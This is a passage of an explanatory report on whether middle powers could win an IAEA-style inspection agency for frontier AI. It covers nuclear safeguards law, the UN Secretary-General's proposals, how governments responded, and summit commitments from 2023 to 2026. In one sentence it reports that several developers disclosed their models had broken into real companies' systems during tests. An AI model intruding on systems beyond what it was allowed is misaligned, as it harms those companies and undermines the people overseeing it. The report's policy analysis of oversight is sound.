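# Middle powers and the idea of an international inspection agency for frontier AI

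## What does the IAEA do, and what would a similar body for AI need?

Since 2023, the UN Secretary-General and others have called for an international body for artificial intelligence (AI) modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In September 2026, twenty countries and the European Commission called for exploring an AI institution able to "enable verification".

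Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build most of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is one of the more detailed designs for an international AI inspection agency. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten very large companies. A middle power is a state that has diplomatic, economic or technical weight but does not lead in frontier AI, which in practice means any state with that weight except the United States and China.

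Verification, independent evaluation and compelled access are also easy to confuse. Verification means that someone other than the party concerned checks whether that party is keeping a stated rule or commitment. Independent evaluation is testing of a model by outsiders, which may rest on the developer's consent and need not check any rule. Compelled access is a legal right to enter premises, see records or test a model whether or not the developer agrees. Suppose a company lets a government laboratory test whether its new model will help design a pathogen. This is independent evaluation. It is also verification only if the company or its government had made a commitment that the result can help check, such as a promise not to release models above a certain level of ability. The access is not compelled if the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

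People who talk about an IAEA-style body for AI usually mean one that would set rules and have a legal right to inspect whether states and companies follow them. The IAEA only partly fits that description.

### What the inspectors may do

Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, allows the agency to examine the design of nuclear facilities, require operating records and send in inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves the material in question. The agency has these rights only in its own projects and in arrangements where the parties ask it to apply safeguards, the system of declarations, measurements and inspections for nuclear material. Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, an agency guide, calls the safeguards provisions "not self-executing". Joining the agency does not oblige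 a state to accept inspection, and a state can accept inspection without joining. In either case the state must first consent, normally by signing a safeguards agreement.

Many early safeguards agreements covered only listed items, such as a particular reactor and the material that passed through it. States mostly asked for them because a foreign supplier wanted assurance that its exports would serve no military purpose. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept much wider safeguards, covering all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The resulting "comprehensive safeguards agreements" follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

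A state with such an agreement first declares its nuclear material and its facilities, including their designs. Inspectors then check the declaration, largely by accountancy. Each area in which an operator can measure what enters and leaves has a book inventory, which is the last physical count plus recorded receipts and production, minus recorded shipments and losses. The inspectors compare this figure with a fresh count.

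Material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

The agency's technical conclusion is that figure for each area and period, with its limits of accuracy. Routine inspections support this calculation, and the template limits their scope. Inspectors may see only the records and the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on in advance. They give 24 hours' notice at stores and processing plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere, although the agency may make some visits unannounced. Routine inspection of reactors is capped at an average of one sixth of a man-year per reactor each year, or 50 inspector-days as the template defines a man-year. The state can also reject individual inspectors, but repeated refusals go to the agency's Board of Governors, on which the most technically advanced states hold designated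 seats.

If the declarations and routine visits leave doubts, the agency may call for a special inspection, which can cover information and places beyond the agreed points. The agency and the state must consult at once, and the agency may then obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they cannot agree, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. The Board can also decide that some action by the state is "essential and urgent", which Rockwood reads to mean that the state must carry it out without delay. The agency therefore has a legal right to access, and a state that refused would be in breach, but the inspectors still could not get in.

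After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been developing nuclear weapons at undeclared sites that this system had missed. In February 1992 the Board affirmed that the agency must check whether a state's declarations are complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that gives inspectors better means of doing so. Its text appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A state that accepts the full Protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites, nuclear fuel research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of sensitive parts such as centrifuge rotor tubes. Inspectors get "complementary access" on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a place on a site they are already visiting. They may also ask to collect air, water, soil or surface samples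 at a specific location the state never declared.

Access under the Additional Protocol is still limited. A state "unable to provide such access" to an undeclared location need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at adjacent places or by other means. It can also ask for "managed access", which protects commercial secrets and other sensitive information but must still let inspectors reach a credible conclusion. An AI inspectorate would need some counterpart to managed access, because a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system) are among a developer's most valuable secrets. *IAEA Safeguards* (Goldschmidt, 2008) points out that, contrary to widespread belief, the Protocol does not give inspectors the access to all places at all times that the Statute promises. Goldschmidt, who had run the agency's safeguards department, wanted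 a temporary protocol that would give the agency stronger powers over states that had already broken their agreements.

The Protocol is also optional for most states. By the end of 2025 it was in force in 144 states, and another 12 had signed it but not brought it into force. Some middle powers, including Brazil, had not accepted it for their own nuclear industries.

The response to a breach depends more on politics than on inspectors. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency's own penalties are limited to curtailing assistance, calling for the return of materials and suspending the state's privileges of membership. Heavier penalties have to come from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent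 members can veto a resolution.

In Goldschmidt's account, the Board declared Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006. The Council's first resolution, in July 2006, imposed no penalty, but later ones imposed sanctions. Libya, which cooperated with the agency after its violations came to light, faced no resolution. The Board's February 2006 decision also asked Iran for access beyond its existing agreements, and Goldschmidt held that such requests do not bind a state unless the Security Council backs them. That is compatible with Rockwood's view of "essential and urgent" action, which concerns duties a state has already accepted.

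The agency deals with governments throughout, which matters for AI because private companies own most of what an inspector would want to see. Rockwood considers a private operator who turns inspectors away. The agency asks the government to get them in, and if the government does not or cannot, the state, not the operator, is in breach of the agreement. A government that signs therefore needs domestic law to back its promise. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* requires US government personnel to accompany the inspectors at all times. Another provision excludes research, pricing and personnel data from complementary access unless the Protocol requires otherwise. At a frontier AI company, research data would be a large part of what inspectors would want to see.

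### Who gets inspected

The full duty to accept safeguards falls on states without nuclear weapons. The NPT does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to accept any, but they have signed "voluntary offer" agreements. Each government offers some or all of its civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which of them, if any, to inspect. The government may withdraw a facility or material after notifying the agency. Each nuclear-weapon state also selects the Additional Protocol measures that it considers useful and compatible with its position, whereas a non-nuclear-weapon state that accepts the protocol must accept every measure.

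An AI agency would reverse this arrangement. The main developers are in the United States and China, so the main sites to inspect would be in two countries that admit nuclear inspectors only by voluntary offer. The governments asking for inspection would mostly have little to inspect, although companies also use data centres abroad and some middle powers have their own developers. Britain and France are privileged states in the nuclear system but middle powers in AI.

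The nuclear inspection system had powerful sponsors who wanted other states inspected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One argument in that literature contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On this account, the NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. The superpowers had the most to hide, but they could agree to the treaty because inspections would mostly take place in those other countries.

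Middle powers asking for AI inspection have no such position. They cannot impose it, and they have little access of their own to offer the United States and China in return. An inspectorate could give the two leading powers a view into each other's laboratories. That might be worth a great deal to them, but they could try to arrange it between themselves, without an agency or any middle power.

Belfield proposes that states should be unable to import advanced AI chips unless an international agency has certified their domestic regulation. This follows nuclear suppliers' old practice of making safeguards a condition of sale. It would give importing countries a strong reason to join, but would do much less to bind the United States, whose export controls on chips are the foundation of the scheme.

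Even states that accept comprehensive nuclear safeguards bargain over how much inspection they allow. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on a civil nuclear deal that would let Riyadh enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. Saudi Arabia had recently taken on a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but the deal did not require it to sign the Additional Protocol, and non-proliferation groups objected. Murphy (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* that in September the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, indicated that an arrangement close to the Protocol on some points was being prepared. By 18 November Grossi was calling the inspection terms "very satisfactory" without the Protocol, according to Murphy (2026) in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. US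 lawmakers had not yet approved the deal.

Saudi Arabia was negotiating as a customer with a supplier that could have made the Protocol a condition of sale. Inspectors can also gain or lose access as wider political agreements change. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and implemented it from 2016 to 2021 under a nuclear deal, but had not brought it into force by the end of 2025. In June 2026, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026), an interim peace accord with the United States gave inspectors access to the country, after Tehran had indicated that key sites would stay off-limits until a final deal.

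### A scale of access for AI

An AI agency with comparable powers would need several things that the nuclear system acquired only gradually. Its inspectors would need a rule to check against and something to measure or test that bears on it. Scholars dispute whether AI has an equivalent of plutonium, and Hatz lists AI's digital, hard-to-detect nature among the usual objections to the comparison. The governments that host the developers would have to sign up, then pass laws that open company premises to inspectors while protecting secrets. The agency would also need a way to ask about undeclared sites, and a consequence for refusal that a powerful state could not simply ignore, which the IAEA has never fully had.

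Belfield would build up to this in stages. Governments would first evaluate frontier models, then develop a network of AI security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, usually with the developers' agreement. Next, governments would negotiate common safeguards at international AI summits. Compliance monitoring would follow, and then trial audits and inspections of data centres. Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades. The IAEA took forty years to get from its Statute to the Additional Protocol.

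Proposals for AI differ widely in how much access they would give inspectors, and "oversight" can refer to any of them. The table lists five levels of access, ordered by how hard each is for a developer to refuse.

| Level of access | What happens | Who can still refuse | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | A developer publishes or reports what it chooses | The developer | Members share information that they judge helpful to the agency |
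| Evaluation by consent | Outsiders test a model under an agreement with its developer | The developer | A state invites inspectors to a place it has no duty to open |
| Evaluation required by national law | A government requires tests or access within its own jurisdiction | The government, by changing or not enforcing the law | A state's own system of accounting for nuclear material |
| International verification of declarations | An international body checks what states or developers have declared | The host state, and the developer where the arrangement leaves it a choice | Routine inspection under a comprehensive safeguards agreement |
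| International inspection without the developer's consent | International inspectors enter premises, see records or test models over the developer's objection, if necessary at undeclared sites | The host state, at the price of a breach | Special inspection, and complementary access under the Additional Protocol |

Compelled access can begin with national law, before any international agency exists. But a national law applies only to companies and activities within that state's jurisdiction, which is a serious limit for a government whose citizens use models that foreign companies train abroad. Some arrangements also combine features of different levels. A voluntary offer agreement has the form of verification of declarations, since it is a treaty with international inspectors, but it is closer in substance to evaluation by consent because the state decides what to offer and can withdraw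 it.

The levels differ in who can stop the process, and their order is a poor guide to how much outsiders learn. A company that lets a skilled team test an unreleased model may reveal more about it than a treaty inspector could learn by counting chips in a data centre. Even at the last level, the host state consents in advance by treaty and can withdraw that consent by leaving. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, for example, lasts only as long as the state remains in the NPT. Overriding a state that has not agreed would take a binding order from the Security Council, which the United States and China can each veto.

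## What has the UN Secretary-General proposed, and how did governments first answer?

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea of an IAEA-style body for AI in June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had suggested one. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post published by OpenAI on 22 May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than any that existed. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers deployed a model.

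The three authors expected the scheme to develop in steps. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could follow. They thought tracking computing power and energy use would "go a long way", which gave them some hope that the scheme was workable. They wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. Models well below the threshold would need no licences or audits. They also suggested a limit, backed by the new organisation, on how much frontier capability could grow each year.

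These powers exceed the IAEA's in one respect, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement lets nuclear inspectors check material but does not let them forbid a state from running a reactor. Altman and his colleagues did not discuss how the United States or China would come to accept such an authority, or what would happen if a developer turned its inspectors away.

### What Guterres said in 2023

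Guterres first responded publicly to the idea at a news conference in New York on 12 June 2023. China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) reports that he was "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today". According to *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, a Reuters story in The New Arab, he called such a model "very interesting" but added that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations".

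Reuters presented the remark as support for AI executives' proposal. That interpretation goes well beyond what Guterres said. He cited the IAEA as an inspiration but named no powers, and the IAEA does many things besides inspecting, including helping countries use nuclear technology. Fortune (2023), reporting the same news conference, described his model as a "knowledge-based" agency with "some regulatory powers", which is much milder than what OpenAI had in mind.

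Guterres's condition mattered more than his endorsement, because a Secretary-General can appoint advisers and argue for an agency, but governments have to negotiate its statute and pay for it. On the day he endorsed the idea, he also said he would set up an advisory body on AI.

Guterres made the fuller case on 18 July 2023, when Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), he welcomed "calls from some Member States for the creation of a new United Nations entity" but did not name the states. His suggested models were the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

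These are very different bodies. The IPCC assesses research but does not carry out inspections, and ICAO works mainly through common standards for civil aviation. A government could welcome everything on Guterres's list without accepting an inspector. He wanted the new entity to help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks and run "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". Monitoring might equally mean inspecting companies or reading what they choose to publish. The entity would also gather expertise for governments that lacked it and could support joint research.

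Guterres acknowledged weaknesses in the nuclear comparison. He told the Council that powerful models were already available to the public, that AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace", unlike nuclear material, and that private companies lead the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. He offered these as reasons why governing AI would be complex. They are also reasons to doubt that inspectors could check AI as effectively as they check uranium, and he did not explain how a new entity would overcome these problems.

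Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and one of two outside experts at the debate, suggested starting more modestly, with testing. He argued that sensible regulation begins with the ability to test a system for a given capability or flaw, and that grand policy ideas would fail without such measurements. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he also warned that there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier systems, which left companies knowing far more than governments. His argument implies that an inspectorate in 2023 would have had few established tests to use.

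In September 2023 Guterres took the idea to the General Assembly. According to The Washington Times (2023), a key message of his opening speech was that leaders should quickly consider a global organisation like the IAEA to deal with both the benefits and the dangers of AI.

### The first answers from governments

Russia gave the clearest refusal in the July debate. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told the Council that Moscow was "opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI", as TIME reported that September.

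The middle powers on the Council mostly talked about other dangers, judging by *UNSC meeting*, Digital Watch's summary of the speeches. Brazil and Switzerland were among those that wanted to ban or strictly regulate lethal autonomous weapons. Ecuador and Malta wanted humans to keep control of military AI. Gabon and Mozambique worried that AI would widen global inequality, and France joined the United States and China in pointing to cyberattacks, disinformation and use by terrorists or criminals. A weapons ban is more drastic than an inspection agency, but it would restrict what armies may use and would not give anyone the right to enter a company that trains a general-purpose model.

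Britain, which chaired the debate, is the country whose position is hardest to determine, because press accounts credited its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, with two different proposals. The Reuters story of 12 June reported that Sunak had "also supported the idea" of an IAEA-like body but did not quote him saying so. Nabil writes in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that Sunak proposed something akin to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and attributes the IAEA model to Altman. The two proposals differ greatly, because a CERN for AI would pool researchers and computers among governments that wished to take part and would have no authority over anyone else's laboratory.

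Sunak did not call for either body in his own statements in 2023. In June he said he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, which left open what the regulator could do. In a speech on 26 October, days before he hosted the first AI safety summit, he proposed an international expert panel inspired by the IPCC and announced a British AI Safety Institute to test new models. He argued that companies should not be left to mark their own homework, which is a case for the independent evaluation such an institute can supply, but he did not ask for international inspectors to have a right of entry.

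The terms of reference for Guterres's advisory body, which TIME obtained, allowed it to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency" in its second report. Aki Enkenberg, who led the Finnish foreign ministry's team on innovation and digital cooperation, called this a "hasty move". Enkenberg argued that existing UN bodies could do much of the work, and that somebody should have looked for gaps in the system before suggesting a new agency. Three years later, Finland and Norway launched the September 2026 call on verification. Enkenberg's remark shows how little support there was for a new agency in 2023 in one of the countries that later led the effort, though it was one official's comment to a magazine and does not prove that the government as a whole reversed itself.

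Amandeep Gill, Guterres's envoy on technology, denied that the terms of reference prejudged the answer. Both men had said they believed a new UN agency would be necessary. Gill hoped governments would be ready to act at the Summit of the Future in September 2024, which he called "the right moment for this agency to be created". But Gill, who had studied the IAEA's history, did not believe in a "cut and paste" of that agency. He imagined something that could start small and "accordion in the international control" if the danger grew.

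Outside experts doubted that even this would find support. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME that cooperation on dangerous technologies was at a "30-year low" and that it might take a serious accident to produce a substantial agreement. Until then, Drexel thought, a body whose members had very few obligations could serve as a foundation. The obstacle, which OpenAI had passed over, was that the United States and China would have to open their most advanced laboratories to foreigners to avert harms that had not yet happened.

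In an August 2023 white paper, Robert Trager of the Centre for the Governance of AI and others proposed an international AI organisation that would certify countries and leave each government to police its own companies. Members would admit products only from companies in certified countries and would withhold AI chips from countries that fell short. Trager thought powerful states would find this less intrusive and be more likely to join. Inspectors would examine a country's regulation rather than the models themselves. The proposal is close to the scheme that Belfield developed in 2024.

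Nabil opposed any global agency that lacked a specific mandate. Nuclear power depends on physical infrastructure and closely guarded knowledge, whereas much of what AI needs is digital and easier to obtain. Governments that agree on little else tend to agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but in 2023 they had no such common view of AI. Nabil pointed to a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2023. India and Russia were among five states that voted against it, and China, Israel and Turkey were among eight that abstained. He argued that if governments could not agree on such a narrow text, they would find it even harder to agree on a broad agency, so the UN should build voluntary frameworks inside its existing institutions.

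Nabil thought barriers to entry in AI were low, but still only a few companies build frontier models, using enormous data centres, which makes these companies easier to find. The point about consensus has held up much better.

### What the Advisory Body recommended instead

Guterres launched his High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023, with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. He called it "the starting point" in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*.

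In their interim report of December 2023, the members put off the question of an agency. They listed the functions that global governance of AI would have to perform, roughly from easiest to hardest, but declined to propose any single model. Regular scientific assessment was among the easiest, monitoring of risks and incidents came much later, and setting norms, together with compliance and accountability, came last. They did not rule out that this last function might require binding rules and enforcement.

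In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, the members again stopped short of an agency. They recommended:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a regular policy dialogue among governments
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to build up skills and capacity
- a global fund
- a framework for data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

None of these would have the right to inspect a developer. The members wrote that if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, governments might need to consider an institution with monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement powers.

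The advisory body started from a different problem from OpenAI's, namely gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. It examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none. A government that takes part in none and has few computers would not obviously ask first for an inspectorate for laboratories in California. It would gain something immediately from a panel, a forum and a fund, which require no concession from the United States or China. Members of the advisory body also disagreed, as experts generally did, about how grave the risks of future systems were, which made a conditional recommendation easier to agree on than a firm one.

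Governments took up the parts that demanded least of them. At the Summit of the Future, where Gill had hoped to see an agency, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, which provided for the panel and the dialogue. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, credit the final report with helping to bring both about. They have some stake in this claim, because their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had proposed such a panel to the Advisory Body, but the order of events supports it.

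By late 2026, a government could have argued that the condition in the final report had been met and that the risks had become "more serious, and more concentrated". Several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, and the heads of some leading laboratories were calling for a slower pace. Development was also still concentrated in a few companies. The government could then have cited the UN's own advisers on what to consider next.

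### The later Council debates and the Red Lines appeal

When the Security Council discussed AI again in December 2024, in a meeting chaired by the United States, Guterres had the new panel and dialogue to promote. He warned that every moment of delay in setting international guardrails increased the risk for everyone. In the September 2025 debate, chaired by South Korean President Lee Jae Myung, he asked for human control over the use of force, coherent rules across countries, protection of the information people rely on, and help for countries without AI capacity. He did not include an agency to inspect developers among these priorities.

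The nuclear comparison remained in use as rhetoric. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, told the 2025 debate that the Council had once risen to the challenges of nuclear weapons and peacekeeping and must now do the same for AI. He called for the Council to lead but did not commit Greece to any particular institution, and a government can make this comparison without wanting inspectors.

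A stronger demand came that same week from outside government. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the opening of the General Assembly, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations backed it at its launch. They included former heads of state and ministers, who signed as individuals, but no governments. The appeal called for verifiable red lines and left governments to decide who would verify them.

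### Guterres's last year

In 2026, Guterres began to put more emphasis on testing. Opening the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, he urged countries to agree on "how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility", according to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. He warned that a patchwork of incompatible rules would otherwise raise costs and protect no one. He also called on countries to adopt a child safety pledge, under which no company should deploy a system accessible to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Outsiders could check whether a company meets that condition, but the company would not have to give them access unless a government wrote the pledge into law.

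On 16 September, as developers' own warnings grew stronger, the Secretary-General warned the leading competitors in AI against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). The Council met again on AI later that month.

His most specific request came on 23 November at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He called on member states to develop within a year a "multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight" (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Express Tribune, 2026). He suggested they start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The story, from the news agency AFP, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China competed for the lead.

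The next day he told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he said aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account", and that AI companies should meet the same standard.

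"Verify" is a stronger word than Guterres had used in his July 2023 speech, but he wanted to verify risk, not compliance with rules. Laboratories can confirm each other's measurements of how dangerous a model is even if no one has made a commitment about it. Verification in the IAEA's sense would require turning his "common baselines" into binding rules and his "independent oversight" into a body entitled to check them. He did not ask for a right of access in either speech as reported, and he spoke of an agency in 2023 but of a framework in the later speech. The later request is easier for governments to accept, and it leaves them to decide whether inspectors would have a right of access, which matters most to an inspector.

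### The candidates to succeed him

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. In Bridgetown he said he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

One candidate for Secretary-General, Ivonne A-Baki, had already gone further, at least in the headlines. Digital Journal ran AFP's 16 September story about her as *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Tonga had nominated A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat, according to Lrytas' Lithuanian version of the story, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She had been Ecuador's trade minister and its ambassador in Washington, and described herself as a very good friend of President Donald Trump.

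The comparison in the headline is AFP's summary. In the remarks AFP quoted, A-Baki warned that a third world war would bring a threat from AI as well as nuclear weapons, and said that humanity's most important tasks were to give up those weapons and regulate AI. She wanted the United States and China to cooperate, and thought a Secretary-General had the authority to step in when the Security Council was paralysed. She did not describe an agency, an inspection or a rule. "Like nuclear weapons" is also an ambiguous standard, because IAEA inspectors have no authority over the arsenals of the recognised nuclear powers.

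Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile, entered the race with a longer record on AI. As UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, she led work on a 2021 privacy report that Hickok and colleagues describe as a foundation for later red-line campaigns. The report recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and placing moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk systems. Governments would impose these measures at home, without depending on an international inspectorate.

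Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) listed eight candidates in mid-September, including Bachelet, A-Baki and Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA.

By 4 December the Security Council had still not chosen anyone. A candidate needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member before the Council can recommend a name to the General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Leaked results of the tenth informal ballot, on 30 November, appear in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press story:

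| Candidate | In favour | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan, the UN's trade chief, had enough votes but faced two possible vetoes. Nusseibeh, who entered the race late, had cut the number of permanent members opposed from three to one in ten days. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told the Associated Press that most diplomats were now looking at these two, but that a vacancy in January was becoming more credible by the day. The UN had not said what would happen in that case, though some diplomats speculated that an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker while the Council kept looking, probably among new candidates.

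## What do the agreed texts from 2023 to mid-2026 say about inspection?

While Guterres was asking for a new body, governments agreed on about ten texts on AI at summits, in the G7 and in the UN General Assembly. None gave outsiders a right to enter a developer's premises or test a model without consent. The texts also contained almost nothing on verification. The closest they came was in Seoul in May 2024, when companies made promises specific enough to check, but nobody was appointed to check them.

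A negotiated text contains only what every party could accept, so it is weak evidence of what each government wanted. If a government asked for inspectors and was refused, the text may not record the request. In July 2023, for example, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity, but the summit declarations of the following year do not mention those calls.

### Testing by invitation

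On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, which came out of talks known as the Hiroshima process. The G7 asked companies to use "independent external testing measures" alongside their own tests, and promised to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help companies stay accountable. That promise led to a reporting framework, launched in February 2025, rather than to outside checks. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, publishes the answers. Readers can compare companies' answers, but the framework gives them no way to check whether the answers are true.

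Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, called the code "a voluntary framework" in July 2026, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Japan's delegation said about 70 countries and regions had endorsed the Hiroshima principles.

Two days after the G7 published its code, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* at Bletchley Park in England. It gives frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met partly through testing and evaluations. It also encourages "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about developers' plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. This wording allows developers to run the tests themselves and decide how much to reveal.

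The next day, a smaller group went further than the declaration by giving governments a part in testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral. They recognised the importance of bringing together governments and "actors developing AI within their countries" to work on testing, which would be done by consent. China, which had signed the declaration, is not on the list. The phrase "within their countries" mattered to middle powers such as Australia because the most capable models were being developed elsewhere.

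Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They supported outside evaluation of potentially dangerous frontier models developed in their own jurisdictions and intended to work on risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris.

A smaller group of leaders had issued the Seoul Declaration a day earlier. In the text the UK government published, they supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". No other summit text comes as close to naming an inspector. But the leaders were referring to their own national efforts, and each government could still decide whether to give its institute any legal powers. For international institutions, they looked to the UN and said they looked forward to the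 final report of Guterres's Advisory Body, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

### Promises that somebody could check

At the same summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the leading American developers, China's Zhipu, and companies from France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

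The companies had now made a commitment that an outsider could verify, although each chose its own thresholds. Their only commitment on outside checks was to explain "how, if at all," outside actors took part in assessing risks. If details were too sensitive to publish, the companies would share them, as appropriate, with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". This wording gives the United States and China priority for information about most frontier models. A middle power whose hospitals and banks depend on one of those models could see the details only if the developer considered it a trusted actor.

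The Seoul commitments are a better starting point for an inspector than anything else governments or companies agreed in this period. A regulator with legal powers could ask for a company's test results and check them against its published thresholds to see whether it had kept its word. That would require a separate law or treaty, which the leaders in Seoul did not propose. In their declaration, they only "note" the companies' commitments.

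No one proposed an inspection agency in Paris in February 2025 either. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that again "note[d] the voluntary commitments" made at the earlier summits. They did not set the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Britain's government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance, which suggests that it stayed out partly because the text was too vague.

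One working group's experience shows how far the summit process was from verification. Asians in Tech's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a repost of a document that seems to come from the Paris preparations, reports that the group's rapporteurs compiled a review from declarations. They decided not to publish it because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify" those declarations. The rapporteurs thought even this checking was beyond their authority, though it was a much smaller task than testing a dangerous model.

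More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. China was again among them, and the United States rejoined. For safety, they relied on voluntary measures by industry and on the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practice. The collection can help a government evaluate a model if the developer allows it.

Who signed each text partly explains its wording. Governments agreed on their strongest language about outside testing in groups that did not include China, first on the second day at Bletchley and then in Seoul. When both the United States and China signed, as they did with the Bletchley Declaration and in New Delhi, testing remained the developers' responsibility or a matter of voluntary cooperation. This is only a correlation across a handful of texts, and it should not be overstated, because the United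 States did not sign the Paris statement and the remaining governments still wrote nothing stronger.

### A panel that studies and a forum that talks

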